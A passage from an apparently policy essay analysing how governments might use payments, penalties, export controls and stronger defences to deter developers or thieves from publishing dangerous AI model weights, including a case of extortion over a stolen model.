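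Disqualification is a mild penalty if the scheme's price is low. A holder that would have received 45 million dollars can publish instead and gain 40 million, so it loses only 5 million. If a successful threat would bring 150 million, the holder does better on average by threatening when the chance of success is above about 4.5%. A higher price would give the holder more to lose, but would also attract speculators.

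A penalty for releasing strengthens the rule. Suppose publication would cost the holder 30 million dollars in lost sales or supplies, leaving it a net gain of only 10 million. Disqualification now costs it 35 million, and it will threaten only if it expects at least a 25% chance of success. Alternatively, the payer could cut the payment to 15 million, which would still be enough to persuade the holder to keep the weights private. The penalty also discourages newcomers, because they would gain less from publishing if nobody paid them.

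Rewards also make penalties more effective. A holder that expects sanctions whatever it does has no reason to hold back, so a threat of sanctions needs a believable promise that restraint will prevent them. A penalty alone also doesn't compensate the holder that would gain most from publishing, which is the one most likely to accept the penalty and publish.

The penalty for threatening must stay well below the penalty for releasing. Otherwise a holder that has already made a threat has little left to lose by carrying it out. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that hostages died more often after Italy raised the punishment for kidnapping closer to that for murder. The death rate fell again once Italy increased the punishment for murdering a hostage. A holder that withdraws its threat should therefore be able to regain eligibility, perhaps after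 a year at a reduced rate.

### Penalties against a powerful state

Penalising a Chinese developer risks a quarrel with China. The main American tool is the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence, which is seldom granted, to sell American technology to a listed company. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list. As of June 2026 the Trump administration had held off listing them to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan 2026).

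Moonshot faced similar threats in July 2026, after it announced Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the administration was considering an Entity List designation and an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Moonshot published the weights on schedule. It may have expected the United States to hold back again, or decided that publishing was worth the risk.

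Penalties have the same time-inconsistency problem as refusals. Once the weights are public, sanctions can't bring them back, and the payer has to pay for enforcement and face any retaliation. Its only reason to go ahead is to deter the next release. A developer from a small country might expect the payer to impose sanctions anyway, but a developer backed by Beijing can reasonably doubt that it will.

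The United States has been more willing to restrict chips. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* required a licence for advanced chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that in the same week Moonshot abandoned a plan to use chips in Indonesia.

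This shows that the United States can hurt Moonshot, but the rule does little to deter a release because it applies whether or not Moonshot publishes. The rule could even encourage publication, since a company short of chips gains more from letting others host its model. To deter release, the payer would have to offer to relax the rule for developers that withheld dangerous weights, which would revive the "chips for safety" trade that the United States rejected in 2024.

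### Export controls on weights

An export control is strongest before publication, while the developer still decides who gets access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most capable models, both of which it hosted. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so within hours it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day, according to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that businesses anywhere could download and run. Z.ai is a Chinese developer, and the US order had no effect on its weights.

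American rules have generally not restricted published weights. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of some closed models but excluded public ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The government never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and that they would do little to reduce risks from abroad.

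A US penalty for publishing weights could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful and points out that every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchases. For example, a December 2025 defence law ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

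Governments can still reduce what a developer earns from publishing. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and its income from paid access reportedly tripled after the release. If American hosts became liable for offering the model, Moonshot would lose some of that income, but criminals who had downloaded the weights could still use them. These controls therefore lower the release value, M, and leave the harm, V, almost unchanged. They need to be in place before the release so that the developer can take them into account when deciding whether to publish.

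### Making a release less harmful

A payer gains bargaining power if a release would do less damage. Hospitals that can restore their records from backups have less to fear from a model that writes ransomware. Software companies can fix the flaws a model is likely to find, and firms that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences.

Suppose such measures cut the harm in the running example from $400 million to $100 million, while the holder would still gain $40 million by publishing. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, they will agree on a payment halfway between M and V.

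| | V = 400 million dollars | V = 100 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Most the payer would rationally pay | 400 million | 100 million |
| Price with equal bargaining power | 220 million | 70 million |
| Chance of payment a newcomer needs at that price | 11% | 67% |
| Result of refusing a demand for 150 million | 250 million worse than paying | 50 million better than paying |
| Equally capable holders the payer could afford at 40 million each | 10 | 2 |

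The most useful change is in the fourth row. The payer no longer needs a law or a reputation to refuse 150 million dollars, because refusing is now in its interest when the threat is made, and everyone can see that.

Harstad's waiting game gives a similar result. When the price falls from 220 million to 70 million dollars, the share of cases that end in a purchase rises from 19% to 48%. The lower harm makes the payer less eager to buy, but the lower price more than offsets this. The result depends on the price falling along with the harm. If the holder kept asking for 150 million dollars, the payer would never buy and the holder would publish.

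Defences that cost 100 million dollars would save 150 million on the first bargain alone. They would also help against a thief, a rival's model, or a holder that no payment could persuade. In a related argument, the International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that American policy has relied too much on denying China chips and should focus more on where AI systems are used, such as cloud services, identity checks and security controls. The British government is adding £90 million of help for small and medium-sized businesses to its ransomware plan.

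However, a payer can't strengthen every defence equally, and the remaining weak points determine the price. When companies got better at restoring locked files, hackers began threatening to publish them. Similarly, if a payer secures its computer networks, the next demand may concern a model that helps with biological weapons, and Amodei expects defences against those weapons to take years. If the worst harm stays at 400 million dollars, the payer can still be made to pay up to that much.

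### A threat too dangerous to refuse

Suppose an anonymous group has stolen a model that could help a small team start an epidemic. The group proves it has the weights and asks for $150 million. The payer estimates that a release would cause $4 billion in harm, and no defence will be ready for months.

The argument for paying is that refusing would let people die to uphold a policy. A rule against payment exists to reduce harm, and letting an epidemic happen to discourage smaller threats would defeat that purpose. Few people would believe that a government would follow the rule that far, so breaking it might damage the government's reputation less than it seems.

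The first reason to refuse is that paying may not prevent a release. The group can keep a copy of the weights, sell it or lose control of it, and may publish even after being paid. If a release would cause 4 billion dollars of harm and paying only cuts the chance of it from 60% to 40%, the payment avoids 800 million dollars of expected harm.

Paying could also encourage imitators. Detotto and colleagues cite an estimate by Patrick Brandt and Todd Sandler that each concession to kidnappers leads to two or three more abductions. If the first payment likewise led to two or three more threats to release models, the payer refused them all, and each resulting release cost 400 million dollars, the total cost of paying would be between 950 million and 1.35 billion dollars. Paying would then be worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of the first release by at least 24 to 34 percentage points. If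 the imitators' models were as dangerous as the first, paying would never be worthwhile.

These figures for the harm from imitators are probably too high, because stealing a powerful model is harder than kidnapping someone and some imitators would be bluffing. Whether to pay depends mainly on how much payment would lower the risk. Paying a company that has kept its promises and wants to stay in business might lower it a lot, while paying thieves who have already shared the files would barely lower it, however terrible the harm.

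A government should also check whether it can avoid bargaining. It can go to court against a company on its own territory, or search the premises of a thief it has identified. It can ask a foreign company's government to step in, and that government has good reason to agree if it is equally at risk from an epidemic.

### Limiting the precedent

If a payer decides it has to pay, the best use of the money is to buy time. It could pay for six months of restraint and spend those months preparing vaccines or fixing software, so that the same threat is worth much less when the contract ends. Imitators would then gain little by making the same demand.

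The payer should offer about what the holder would gain by publishing, even if the holder demands much more. If the payment is less than the cost of building a model, others can't profit by building one just to threaten its release. This won't work with a thief, who spent little to get the model and may gain nothing from publishing it.

A payer can try to recover money paid to criminals. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid hackers 75 bitcoin in May 2021, and the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of them a month later. Arrests after payment also make the crime look less attractive. But a payer that treated a lawful developer this way would have the problem the United States had with Iran, whose next deal required that Iran receive the benefits before doing its part.

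A law could also define the exception in advance, allowing payment only if an independent panel found that the harm would exceed a set figure and that payment would greatly reduce the risk. This would keep a frightened minister from calling every case exceptional. The panel should keep the figure secret, however, because speculators would otherwise learn how dangerous a model has to be to qualify for payment.

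Whether to keep the payment secret is harder to judge. Secrecy keeps potential imitators from learning that the threat worked, and announcing the payment might reveal what the model can do. But secrecy doesn't stop the recipient from making another demand. If the secret leaked, outsiders would reasonably suspect that there had been other payments, and the payer's public refusals would lose their value. Secrecy also denies voters the chance to object to a policy carried out in their name.

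The payer could keep different parts of the bargain secret for different lengths of time. Details of the dangerous capability should stay secret for as long as they could help someone reproduce it. A committee of legislators should learn of the payment immediately, and the public once defences are in place. The payer could then also publish anything that would discourage imitators, such as a low price, an arrest or the recovery of the money.
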